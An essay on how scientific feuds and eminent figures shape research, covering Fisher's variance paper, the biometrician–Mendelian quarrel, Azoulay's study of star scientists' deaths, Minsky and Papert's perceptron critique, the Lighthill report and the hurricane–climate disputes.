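With one gene, people would come in three heights, and the gene's effect would be easy to spot. With ten genes and a shortest possible height of 160 centimetres, heights run from 160 to 180 in steps of one centimetre, and about three-quarters of people are within two centimetres of 170. Differences in diet and health blur the steps, producing the smooth bell-shaped curve that biometricians found when they measured people. These numbers are invented, and real height depends on far more genes with much smaller effects.

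The spread also lasts, because discrete factors pass through each generation unchanged and the inherited variance (the average squared distance from the mean) stays the same. If the parents' contributions blended like paint, random mating would halve that variance in every generation, and natural selection would soon have little variation to act on. In *A century of variance*, Charlesworth and Edwards (2018) use a simulated cross between two stocks to show why biologists believed in blending for so long. The stocks differ in ten genes, and the first generation of offspring falls between them. The extra variation that reappears in the second generation is hard to detect with only 100 offspring.

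Mendel had already suggested the idea of many small factors, and by 1910 Herman Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and Edward East in the United States had tested it on plants. Fisher worked out what it implied for the correlations that Galton and Pearson had measured. He split the total variance of a trait, V, into parts. The additive part, A, is the variance predictable from the number of copies of each factor, and the dominance part, D, comes from pairs of factors whose effects don't simply add up. The rest comes mostly from the environment. If mating is random, the correlation between parent and child is A/(2V), and the correlation between brothers and sisters is (A/2 + D/4)/V.

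A parent–child correlation of 0.45 therefore implies that about 90 percent of the variance in height is additive. Fisher also allowed for tall people's tendency to marry one another, which raises the correlations. Modern estimates put the genetic share of variation in height at about 80 percent. Fisher was less successful in explaining why siblings are more alike in height than parents and children (a correlation of 0.54 against 0.45). He attributed the difference to dominance, but later research points mainly to the environment siblings share.

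Fisher submitted the paper to the Royal Society in June 1916. The Society sent it to Pearson and Punnett, who had been on opposite sides of the old quarrel, and neither Pearson's report (1916) nor Punnett's (1916) recommended publication. Provine, quoted in The Finch and Pea's *Peer reviewers rejected Fisher's paper that defined variance* (2013), writes that the referees suggested that Fisher withdraw it. Fisher then sent the paper, *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, to the Royal Society of Edinburgh, which received it on 15 June 1918 and published it that October. Fisher helped pay for the printing.

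Loyalty to one side of the feud can't explain the rejection, because the Mendelian and the biometrician reached the same verdict. Perhaps a paper that reconciled the two sides pleased neither. Competence may also have been a problem. Punnett was not a mathematician, and in 1908 he had needed help from G. H. Hardy, a Cambridge mathematician, with a much simpler question about Mendelian proportions. Pearson could follow the mathematics, but Fisher was correcting him. Very few people in Britain understood both subjects and had no stake in the answer, though Yule may have been one. In a larger field, the Society would have had more referees to choose from.

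The rejection delayed publication of the theory by about two years at most, out of the sixteen between Yule's first paper and Fisher's. Both referees' reports were in by August 1916, and Edinburgh received the paper 22 months later, during the war. Pearson's control of *Biometrika* probably affected Fisher's career more. Fisher had wanted to publish there since he was an undergraduate, but he succeeded only once, in 1915, and Pearson turned down another of his papers in 1920.

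### Did the feud delay population genetics?

The case for a long delay rests mainly on those sixteen years. By 1902 Yule had seen that the two theories were compatible, Pearson had the data, and Bateson's group was doing the breeding experiments. People who could have worked together spent their time trying to prove each other wrong. According to Olby's *The Dimensions of Scientific Controversy* (1989), Provine's account concentrates on strong personalities and their clashes as well as the scientific arguments. The philosopher David Hull called the dozen or so years of haggling "an inexplicable embarrassment".

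Nordmann does not find the quarrel embarrassing, because he thinks both sides were Darwinians who disagreed about what to do next. In his view, Darwin had left them room either to take variation as given and trace statistically how selection acted on it, or to look for its causes. Pearson held that science describes and never explains, so he considered an accurate formula a complete theory of heredity. Bateson considered the same formula a way of avoiding the question. They could have been polite to each other and still pursued different research agendas, though Nordmann allows that their animosity may have sharpened the disagreement.

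Olby was replying to two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Barry Barnes, who had traced the controversy to the social interests of the two sides. He doubts that such an account explains the quarrel between Weldon and Bateson, even if it works for Pearson and Bateson. He pays more attention to how Weldon's and Bateson's ideas about evolution diverged.

The dates support Nordmann and Olby on one point, that the quarrel can't have caused Bateson and Weldon's disagreement about evolution. Bateson was already writing about discontinuous variation in 1891, while the two were still friends. But when he read Mendel's paper in 1900, the friendship had been over for about five years, and Weldon and Pearson encountered Mendelism as a theory promoted by a man they distrusted. They had scientific reasons for doubting it, but their distrust of Bateson also made them unlikely to consider it sympathetically.

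Pearson was also less opposed to Mendel than the usual story suggests. By 1904 he accepted Mendel's basic idea for traits that come in distinct kinds, and in 1909 he suggested a way of combining it with biometry. His *Note on the Skin-Colour of the Crosses Between Negro and White*, in *Biometrika*, credits Mendel with a "paramount service" in drawing attention to the separation of factors, but denies that it happens everywhere. This weakens the picture of a man blinded by hatred more than it weakens the claim of a delay, because a theory that joined the two subjects had to apply Mendel's factors to continuous traits, the step Pearson had rejected.

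Shan objects to the idea of two sides. Historians usually count Yule, Darbishire and Weldon as biometricians, yet all three came to think the theories could be compatible, and each combined them in his own way. In his last manuscript, Weldon attempted a new theory to reconcile Galton with Mendel. Much of the important work also happened elsewhere. Wilhelm Johannsen in Denmark coined the word "gene", and Walter Sutton in the United States and Theodor Boveri in Germany linked heredity to chromosomes. Two standard histories of genetics from 1965 don't mention the controversy. Historians took it up in the 1970s, and Shan reports a suggestion that they relied heavily on Punnett's memoir.

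Shan argues convincingly that opinions varied. But researchers can form a camp without sharing a doctrine, if they mostly work with and trust one another and distrust a rival group. Darbishire's fable describes camps of this kind, and his own theory belonged to neither. The two sides may therefore have been real social groups even if their members' views did not divide neatly between them.

Other countries had no such feud, so events there are the best test of its effect. Wilhelm Weinberg, a German physician, published a mathematical treatment in 1910 that resembled Fisher's in many ways. It allowed for several genes, for dominance and for the environment that relatives share. Hardly anyone noticed, and Fisher didn't know of it. Hill attributes the neglect of Weinberg's work to its difficulty and to its being in German, and in the case of another paper, to its publication in an obscure provincial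 journal. In the United States, Wright developed a more restricted treatment. So researchers elsewhere had the main idea at about the same time, but it didn't lead quickly to an established science anywhere.

Weldon's death in 1906 provides another test, and economists have since applied the same kind of test to many scientists at once. If Weldon had been the main obstacle, the two approaches should have come together soon after he died. That took another twelve years, though Pearson was still alive and still had his journal.

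My own reading of such evidence would need a date for when Yule's idea would otherwise have caught on, and no one has one.

### Weldon's unfinished book

Radick sees a different loss to the field. He argues that Weldon's death left genetics with the wrong emphasis. Weldon held that the effect of a hereditary factor depends on its surroundings, including the other factors present, the developing body and the outside world. He was setting this out in a book, *Theory of Inheritance*, when he died. According to Radick, Bateson feared by the winter of 1905–6 that Weldon was close to winning the argument. After Weldon's death, Mendel's peas became the standard introduction to heredity, and students learned to think of context as a complication. Radick also thinks that the bitterness of the quarrel made both men more creative and so helped to produce the ideas that were later lost.

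Jamieson and Radick tried to test part of the claim by teaching genetics as if Weldon had won. At the University of Leeds in autumn 2013, 28 second-year humanities students took a course of nine lectures that began with the many causes of heart disease. The lecturer described genes as "involved in" a trait, never "for" it, and left out Mendel's peas. The comparison group was 28 first-year biology students on the university's ordinary genetics course. Both groups filled in a questionnaire before and after their course. A lower score meant less belief that genes alone determine what people are like.

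The average score in the Weldonian group fell from −3.87 to −6.75, a statistically significant change. The average in the ordinary course went from −4.46 to −4.29, which was not significant. Both groups improved by about one mark out of 16 on basic knowledge of genetics, so the Weldonian course did not seem to leave its students knowing less.

Jamieson and Radick call the study exploratory and list its weaknesses. They did not assign students to the courses at random, and the groups differed in subject and year. The ordinary course had 33 lectures and a different teacher. The questionnaire scored poorly on a standard check of whether its items measure the same thing, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted. Endersby (2025), in a review of *Disputed Inheritance*, praises the book's history as probably definitive but thinks the differences between the groups make it almost impossible to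 conclude anything from the experiment. Even a flawless version couldn't show that biologists would have adopted Weldon's emphasis if he had lived, because it would show only how a course affects students.

The narrower point that teaching still neglects the environment has better support. *Mendelian or Multifactorial?*, a study by Schmid, Lee and colleagues, including Radick, found that undergraduate genetics assessments concentrate on genes and rarely include the environment.

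In *Is Mendelism wrong?*, the geneticist Brian Charlesworth (2025) rejects the larger argument. He accepts that Weldon was right to stress how complicated variation is, but defends the importance of Mendel's rules and the experimental evidence behind them. Some of the early history supports him. Yule included the environment in a Mendelian model in 1906, and Weinberg criticised the biometricians in 1910 for making too little allowance for it. In a 1915 book, the American geneticist T. H. Morgan and his students wrote that every trait results from hereditary factors reacting with one another and with the environment. Radick replies that Morgan's group stated the principle once and then ignored it for the rest of the book. Mendelians therefore did not need Weldon to tell them about the environment, but they had little reason to put it at the centre of their research, because the experiments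 that worked best kept it constant.

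## How a powerful opponent keeps others out of a line of work

Deterrence happens when researchers avoid a problem because they expect a leading figure to oppose them, even though nobody has turned them away. It is harder to document than gatekeeping because a researcher who decides not to start a project usually leaves no record, whereas historians can read the referees' reports that Pearson and Punnett wrote.

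The philosopher Kevin Zollman points out in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* that scientists usually have more ideas than time to work on them. When choosing, they may consider whether an idea is too controversial to be worth the effort of getting it accepted. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers, adds in the same article that star scientists can have power without using it, because many colleagues have a stake in the success of their ideas. A star may therefore deter people without being hostile or even knowing it. The people deterred may also overestimate the danger, just as structural biologists greatly overestimated their chances of being scooped.

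### What happened after 452 deaths

If leading figures deter others, we would expect newcomers to move into a subject after its leading figure dies. Weldon's death was a single case, but *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined hundreds of deaths together.

The three economists started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 percent of the profession. They counted scientists as elite if they had, for example, unusually large grants, many citations or patents, membership of a national academy, or an early-career prize. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They died at an average age of 61, about two-fifths of them suddenly.

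To define the subfields these people had worked in, the economists took each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life and used PubMed, the main database of medical research, to find the papers closest to it in subject. PubMed matches papers by their keywords, titles and abstracts, not by who cites or works with whom. One subfield consists of a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, and the 72 related papers that PubMed found. These subfields are very narrow, and half of them had 58 papers or fewer when the star died.

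For comparison, the economists found similar papers led by stars who were still alive. Each match came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors and citations, and had a lead scientist of about the same age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of the hepatitis C virus. The economists compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

The economists used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. They needed the comparison because subfields grow and shrink anyway. In both groups, activity peaked about two years before the death (or the matching date) and then declined. As an invented example, suppose outsiders published 100 papers a year in each group before the death, then 80 a year in the matched subfields and 87 in the subfields that lost a star. Both numbers fell, but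 87 is about 9 percent more than 80, and the economists would attribute that 9 percent to the death. This is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same path had the star lived, which is plausible because they had moved together until then.

| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | Change relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
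| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the next 4% | +26% |
| By everyone else, in the less-cited half | no clear change |

These are average differences over the years after the death, and both the fall and the rise grew with time. After five years, the extra papers from non-collaborators had made up for those that former co-authors were no longer writing. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

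Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's old competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions using more recent ideas from elsewhere, and the growth was strongest among papers that did not cite the star. They did not overturn what the subfield believed. They also did not publish more in total, so their papers in this subfield replaced papers they would otherwise have written in others.

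### Did the stars block anyone?

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept people out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. But papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the deaths of the more eminent stars, those with an above-average number of citations, against a statistically uncertain 4 percent after the deaths of the rest. The economists concluded that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to keep outsiders away.

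The star's friends may have had more direct control. Among the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent where few or no former co-authors had sat on NIH panels, with no detectable rise where more of them had. The rise was 16 percent where co-authors had written few journal editorials and 9 percent where they had written many. The economists used editorials as a rough sign of who edited journals. Subfields whose members often wrote papers together also attracted fewer newcomers. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that a camp can keep outsiders away after its leader dies. That would fit the long wait between Weldon's death and Fisher's paper.

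However, the economists studied deaths rather than feuds. They did not measure whether anyone disliked or feared the star, or ask the newcomers why they came. Some newcomers may not have known that the star had died, and Undark raises the possibility that journal editors had room for others because they were receiving fewer papers from the star's group. The subfields that gained most were also ones where the star's work had been losing momentum, so newcomers may have seen an opportunity for new research as well as the absence of an opponent.

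It is also unclear how far the result applies to young fields. The fields studied were established, with hundreds of possible newcomers, many journals and a large public funder. A young field may have no outsiders able to step in. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that some control over entry might even help a new field, because its members could then build on shared methods. In a working-paper version revised in 2018, they wrote that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", though they doubted that stars were bad for science overall. In the published article, they call the consequences for society ambiguous, which seems the safer conclusion.

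### Rosenblatt, Minsky and the perceptron

The best-known story of deterrence in AI is about neural networks. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built a machine called the perceptron that learned to tell simple patterns apart. The US Navy helped pay for it, and Rosenblatt made bold predictions to the press. Most other AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. One of its leaders was Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had worked on neural networks himself. In 1969, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical book about the limits of such machines. According to the usual story, the book stopped research on neural networks for about fifteen years.

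The simplest example of what the book was about is a function called exclusive or (XOR). A machine receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. To compute XOR, the machine must meet four conditions:

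- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
- With only the first input at 1, the answer must be "yes", so a is greater than t.
- With only the second input at 1, the answer must be "yes", so b is greater than t.
- With both inputs at 1, the answer must be "no", so a + b is at most t.

The second and third conditions imply that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

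Minsky and Papert proved much more general results about perceptrons whose intermediate units each take input from part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots in an image is odd or even only if at least one of those units takes input from every dot. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires units that take input from more dots as the image gets larger, so no fixed limit on the number of dots per unit is enough.

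An extra layer of units solves XOR. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 if both are, and a final unit outputs 1 if the first does and the second doesn't. Getting a machine to learn this arrangement for itself was harder. Rosenblatt had a rule for adjusting a single layer of weights after each mistake, and it was certain to succeed if suitable weights existed. With two layers, nobody in the field had a good way to tell which weights in the first layer had caused an error. The units could output only 0 or 1, so a small change to a weight usually made no difference to the final output. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected research on deeper networks to be sterile, but they presented this as an intuition and said that finding out whether they were right was an important problem.

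### How the book became the official reason

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in the controversy over neural networks. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In a later article, Olazaran argues that researchers at the time interpreted Minsky and Papert's results differently. In the official history, the two had shown that neural networks could not progress and had to be abandoned. Olazaran attributes this history to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and lines of authority. Researchers rewrote it after neural networks revived, but commentators still repeat the version in which Minsky and Papert's book settled the matter, as an essay in the online journal Triple Ampersand (2020) discusses.

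Olazaran follows a school of sociology that refuses to explain the end of a dispute by one side's technical superiority, because the dispute is meant to decide which side is superior. This approach goes too far when applied to Minsky and Papert's theorems, which would be true whoever had the funding. It is more convincing for deeper networks, where Minsky and Papert had offered only a judgment. A young researcher in 1970 who heard that the most prominent people in AI had discredited neural networks had good reason to choose another subject, and might never have read the book closely enough to notice the difference between the theorems and the judgment.

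The evidence for a personal feud is mixed. Minsky and Rosenblatt had known each other since high school in New York, where they were a year apart. They argued loudly at conferences but are said to have remained on friendly terms. In a 1988 essay, *One AI or Many?*, Papert told the standard story as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences get on well until a rich lord, the US defence research agency DARPA, arrives with his money. One sister becomes jealous and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other. Papert was mocking this version, but he admitted that there had been some hostility behind the book. He also wrote that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were using up money and effort that belonged elsewhere. His hostility was at least partly towards a line of research, and it came from a disagreement over what AI should study.

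Money probably mattered more than anyone's feelings. From the early 1960s, the defence agency, then called ARPA, paid for large symbolic AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, while Rosenblatt depended on smaller military funders. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an anonymous online history, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research on how much less Rosenblatt received. The agency decided to build up symbolic AI well before the book came out, but leaders of symbolic AI also advised the agency, so their opinions are hard to separate from its spending.

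Some groups had also left neural-network research before 1969. At the Stanford Research Institute, a team that had built neural-network machines switched in the mid-1960s to Shakey, a robot controlled mainly by symbolic programs. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University, which had trouble training networks with more than one layer, applied its methods to filtering signals. Minsky and Papert had been presenting their results for several years by then, so we can't rule out their influence, but these groups had also run into the difficulty of training multilayer networks themselves.

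Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, aged 43. That left neural networks without their best-known defender, and Azoulay and colleagues' figures for former co-authors suggest how much such a loss can matter. Minsky's death or retirement would have been a more useful test of whether his opposition kept others out. But neural networks came back in the mid-1980s while he and Papert were still eminent and critical, and in 1988 they reissued their book with a new chapter disputing the revival. Before the revival, computers had become faster and researchers had learned to train deeper networks by backpropagation, using units whose output changes gradually instead of switching between "yes" and "no". Minsky's opposition therefore can't have been enough to keep people out once the method worked.

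Deterrence may still have delayed the training method. Linnainmaa's calculation existed by 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it in neural networks later that decade. Few people were looking for it, and if more had been, someone might have shown its value several years before 1986. But research continued in Japan and Finland, where ARPA did not control funding, and it produced interesting networks without starting a boom. The lack of a good training method and fast computers seems to explain most of the gap. The small number of people working on the problem explains some of the rest, but it isn't possible to say how many stayed away because of Minsky and how many because there were no grants.

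Some people weren't put off. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972 and kept to the subject, though his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had by then lost faith in it and urged him to change. Longuet-Higgins was also involved in a quarrel over the direction of AI in Britain.

### Edinburgh and the Lighthill report

Donald Michie started a small AI group at Edinburgh in 1963. Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in the mind, and the psychologist Richard Gregory moved there from Cambridge in 1967 to work with him. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to understand the brain. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that they disagreed about the aims of AI from the start and got on worse and worse. Bushell (2025), a Royal Society archivist,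 adds in *Brain boxes* that they competed for computer equipment and couldn't agree who should do the administration after Gregory left in 1970. The university reorganised the department into separate units under a committee, but the tension continued.

Britain's Science Research Council paid for much of this work. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill then spent 39 working days on a survey of AI, which the council published in 1973 with four replies. John McCarthy, a founder of AI who led the Stanford laboratory, notes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

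Lighthill divided the subject into three parts. He approved of automation for practical purposes (A) and of computer models of the brain and nervous system (C). The third part, the "bridge" (B), was mainly the building of general-purpose robots and was supposed to link the other two. He thought it had achieved little, a judgment that harmed Michie most, and he doubted that AI was a single subject. One reason for the disappointing results was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows far faster than computing power. If a program considers ten options at each step, there are a hundred possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten.

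Howe, who had taken over Gregory's group, says the research council invited Lighthill because it had heard about the discord among Edinburgh's senior staff. The dates fit, since Gregory had left the year before. Bushell's explanation is that the council was worried British AI wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, and that both Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers. The council might have ordered a review for those reasons even if Edinburgh's senior staff had got along.

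Jon Agar, a historian who has used Lighthill's papers, puts more weight on what Lighthill already believed. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that robots built for their own sake failed this test. Agar also shows that the council gave Lighthill some direction at the outset, although it presented the report as independent.

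Some of Agar's evidence does point to the quarrel. Lighthill consulted Alan Cook, an Edinburgh professor who was about to move to Cambridge, and Agar suspects that Cook spoke especially frankly. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and wrote that his report had helped AI there to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This shows that he knew about the quarrel and approved of how it ended. But he wrote the letter nine years after his report was published, and had an interest in showing that it had done good. Agar also quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who found that the publicity and light teaching duties of Michie's department had caused wider resentment among other departments.

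Lighthill heard from both sides. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he lists Michie, Gregory and Longuet-Higgins among the many people he consulted, and takes sole responsibility for the opinions in it. Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too hastily and had consulted too few AI experts, especially abroad.

The replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) made the split at Edinburgh public. Michie defended the robots and asked for better computers. Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. He argued that the main scientific value of AI was to explain human thought, and proposed calling such work "cognitive science". Bushell thinks this can't have helped relations between the two men and probably hastened Longuet-Higgins's move to Sussex in 1974. But Longuet-Higgins already held much the same view of AI when he came to Edinburgh,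 so his reply needn't have been revenge.

The division between automation and the study of the brain, and the doubt about whether they belonged together, were also older than the quarrel. In a report for the same council in the mid-1960s, before his colleagues arrived from Cambridge, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computing at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the drawing is so like Lighthill's that Lighthill must have taken the idea from it, directly or indirectly. The quarrel may have persuaded the council to ask for a review, and it may have made the bridge look weaker because the people meant to build it could no longer work together.

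After Lighthill's judgment, British academics lost confidence in AI for about a decade, according to Howe. The judgment could deter people far from Edinburgh, because anyone proposing a general-purpose robot could now expect scepticism. At Edinburgh, a team had just built Freddy II, a robot that picked parts out of a heap and assembled them. In the following decade, the main department worked mostly on automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation, and Michie had a separate unit. Robotics became a main line of research again after 1983, when the government's Alvey programme put new money into computing. The department's academic staff then grew from 4 to 15, although Lighthill was still alive and had not changed his mind.

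In the United States, DARPA had no part in the quarrel at Edinburgh, but it also cut back open-ended AI research in the mid-1970s and asked for practical results. Lighthill's report may have encouraged this a little, but Congress had already been pressing the agency to fund work with a clear military use. British AI would therefore probably have faced cuts even if Michie and his colleagues had stayed friends, though perhaps later, and perhaps without a published report criticizing robot research.

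## When hostile critics set the questions: climate science

Hostile critics can draw researchers into a subject or drive them away from one. Critics usually attack a field where its evidence is weakest, and researchers may feel that silence would look like an admission that the critics are right. They then work for months on a reply instead of on another problem. They may also avoid a subject because work on it could help their opponents.

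Climate science has had two kinds of hostile critic. Some were colleagues who had stopped trusting one another, and their quarrels were personal, like Bateson and Weldon's. Others were companies, lobby groups and politicians who opposed cuts in greenhouse gas emissions and attacked the science behind them, whoever had done it. These organised political attacks continue even if the scientists all get on well. The two kinds overlap, since a lobbyist can quote one scientist against another.

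### Landsea's resignation

Four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004. That October, a Harvard centre held a telephone press conference on hurricanes and global warming. Kevin Trenberth of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado was one of the speakers. He was also a lead author for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research every few years. He had recently asked Christopher Landsea, a hurricane specialist at the US government's weather and ocean agency, NOAA, to write about Atlantic hurricanes for his chapter, but Landsea withdrew in January 2005.

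In an open letter, Landsea wrote that, to his knowledge, none of the speakers had done research on how hurricane activity varies. Studies had found no reliable long-term rise in the number or strength of hurricanes, and the latest modelling suggested that their winds and rainfall might increase by about 5 percent by 2080. He had warned Trenberth of this before the event, and he now doubted that Trenberth could oversee an impartial assessment. When he complained, IPCC leaders told him that Trenberth had spoken as an individual and that the media had exaggerated. Landsea replied that the organisers had introduced Trenberth as an IPCC author and that the recordings confirmed the press reports.

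Trenberth (2008), in *Kevin Trenberth On Developments Related To Landsea*, denies that he blamed the 2004 season on global warming. He says he told reporters that natural variation was dominant, but that the oceans and air in which hurricanes form were changing, which should make storms stronger and wetter. He accepts that he had not yet published on hurricanes specifically, though he had worked on storms, rainfall and water vapour. He considers Landsea's letter a political act. He adds that Landsea was one of 66 contributors to the chapter and could not resign from something he did not belong to.

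*Storm Watch* (Schneider 2005), an independent report in *American Scientist*, gives each man some support. It found that Trenberth had not explicitly blamed warming for the Florida storms. But he had described a "longer-term trend that we associate with global warming" on top of the natural variation, and a listener could easily have thought he meant a trend in hurricanes. The moderator had indeed introduced him as an IPCC author, though Trenberth said it was clear that he was not speaking for the panel. Landsea did not dismiss the effect of warming, but he thought it was too small to measure.

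The two men were therefore closer on the science than the letter suggests. Both thought that natural variation was large and that warming might strengthen hurricanes somewhat. They fell out over how much a scientist with an official role should tell reporters before the evidence is in.

The quarrel did affect what Trenberth studied. He answered Landsea with a paper in *Science* in June 2005, and by 2008 he had co-written at least four more on hurricanes. But two of those were about Hurricane Katrina or the record 2005 season, which might have drawn him to the subject anyway.

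### The 2005 papers and the fight over them

Two other papers in 2005 started a much larger dispute. In August, Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that hurricanes had become far more destructive since the 1970s as the oceans warmed. His measure, the power dissipation index, adds up the cube of a storm's wind speed over its lifetime. The index had risen by about half in the Atlantic and the north-west Pacific.

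Because the index depends on the cube of wind speed, winds that are 5 percent stronger raise it by about 16 percent. If storms were no more frequent and lasted no longer, winds would have to be about 14 percent stronger to raise the index by half. Emanuel reported that storms had lasted longer, but the increase in the index was still much larger than expected from theory and models.

In September, Peter Webster, Greg Holland, Judith Curry and Hai-Ru Chang reported that the number of Category 4 and 5 hurricanes, the two strongest classes, had nearly doubled worldwide since the 1970s, although the total number of hurricanes had not risen. Katrina had flooded New Orleans less than three weeks earlier, so both papers received enormous publicity.

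Landsea and others objected that forecasters had become better at recognising strong storms, so the recorded increase might not be real. In response, Emanuel modestly revised some of his correlations. Philip Klotzbach, of Colorado State University, looked only at 1986 to 2005, when the data were more reliable, and found a rise of about 10 percent in the strongest storms between the first decade and the second.

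Some of the argument was personal. In November 2005, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Harvard speakers "misguided" in an article he published with Landsea and three others. Trenberth and two fellow speakers replied that one could expect little else from "a bunch of guys who have no expertise in climate change", and signed their reply as the misguided participants.

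The harshest critic was William Gray, who had pioneered seasonal hurricane forecasts and taught both Landsea and Holland. He called human-caused global warming a hoax and accused other scientists of promoting it for research money. He attributed the busy seasons to slow natural changes in ocean circulation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2006 on the insults he and Curry had exchanged.

Curry discussed the evidence on Climate Audit, a blog popular with critics of mainstream climate science. In *Curry's Comments on Klotzbach*, she objected that Klotzbach's twenty years of data were too few to show a trend, but conceded that critics had a legitimate point about the length of her own 35-year record. In the discussion below, she placed researchers on a scale from 1 (greenhouse warming explains the whole increase) to 10 (it explains none). She gave Emanuel a 1, Holland 2, Trenberth 2.5,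 herself and Webster 3.5, and Landsea 8. She gave Gray a 15 because he expected the world to cool within a few years. These are one participant's ratings, but they suggest that most hurricane researchers were between the extremes and disagreed about how much warming mattered.

In *Mixing Politics and Science* (Curry, Webster and Holland, 2006), three of the scientists under attack complained that scientists were trading attacks and rebuttals in the media and online without the rigour of ordinary scientific debate. To sort the objections, they broke their hypothesis into a chain of three claims: greenhouse gases warm the tropical oceans, warmer oceans make hurricanes stronger on average, and the strongest hurricanes have become more common worldwide. An objection mattered only if it weakened one of these claims, so they could set aside complaints about motives and concentrate on the evidence.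 In *Fact, Fiction, and Friction in the Hurricane Debate*, Mann and Schmidt (2006) thought the three had judged the objections fairly, while noting that the three were open about which side they were on.

The fight also took time away from research. In a comment below Mann and Schmidt's post, Curry recalled an interview in which Emanuel said that media attention and meetings with decision-makers had put his research six months behind. She also wrote that in 2005 NOAA had repeatedly dismissed any link between hurricanes and climate change, and that its administrator had avoided saying what caused global warming. Her criticism of the government agency's public position is separate from Landsea's distrust of Trenberth, even though Landsea worked at NOAA.

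### Research on the old storm records

The most useful dispute was over the storm records. Before aircraft began flying into hurricanes in the 1940s and satellites began tracking them in the 1960s, forecasters knew mainly about storms that met a ship or a coast. In January 2007, Holland and Landsea debated the early storm counts at a meeting of the American Meteorological Society. Holland said that the rise in Atlantic storms over the past century was too large to be the result of flawed data. Landsea disagreed and showed a slide of cavemen, one with his own face. "I'm the caveman that put that database together," he said, as Mooney reported in *AMS Dispatch*.

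Gabriel Vecchi and Thomas Knutson, both at a NOAA laboratory, then estimated how many storms earlier observers had missed. They compared the routes of ships in earlier decades with the tracks of modern storms and counted the storms those ships would have missed. As a hypothetical example, if the ships of 1900 would have met eight out of ten modern storms, a season with eight recorded storms probably had about ten. This adjustment greatly weakened the evidence for a long-term rise in the number of storms.

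Landsea joined Vecchi, Knutson and Lennart Bengtsson to examine how long the storms had lasted. Almost all the apparent increase came from storms that lasted less than two days, which are the easiest to miss. The remaining storms showed a much smaller increase, which was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment for missing storms.

Other researchers, including James Kossin, checked the strength of storms by reducing old and new satellite images to the same quality and using one method to estimate the winds in all of them. They found that the official records exaggerated the upward trend, as Landsea had argued. But the strongest storms had still become stronger worldwide since 1981, as Emanuel and Webster's group had argued.

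Landsea's objections clearly helped to set this agenda, but the personal quarrel may have added little. He and his colleagues had been rechecking the Atlantic database since the late 1990s, well before he fell out with Trenberth. The 2005 papers made small errors in the old records matter much more, and Katrina made the question more urgent, so scientists who disagreed politely would have had the same reasons to check the data.

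### How Emanuel, Holland and Landsea came to sign one assessment

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, set up a team of experts to advise national weather services on tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons. Its ten members included Emanuel, Holland and Landsea, and Knutson led the writing. The team published its assessment as *Tropical cyclones and climate change* (Knutson, McBride and colleagues, 2010). The signatories ranged from 1 to 8 on Curry's scale, though neither Trenberth nor Gray was among them. They reviewed existing results, both their own and other people's, rather than designing a new study together as opponents do in an adversarial collaboration.

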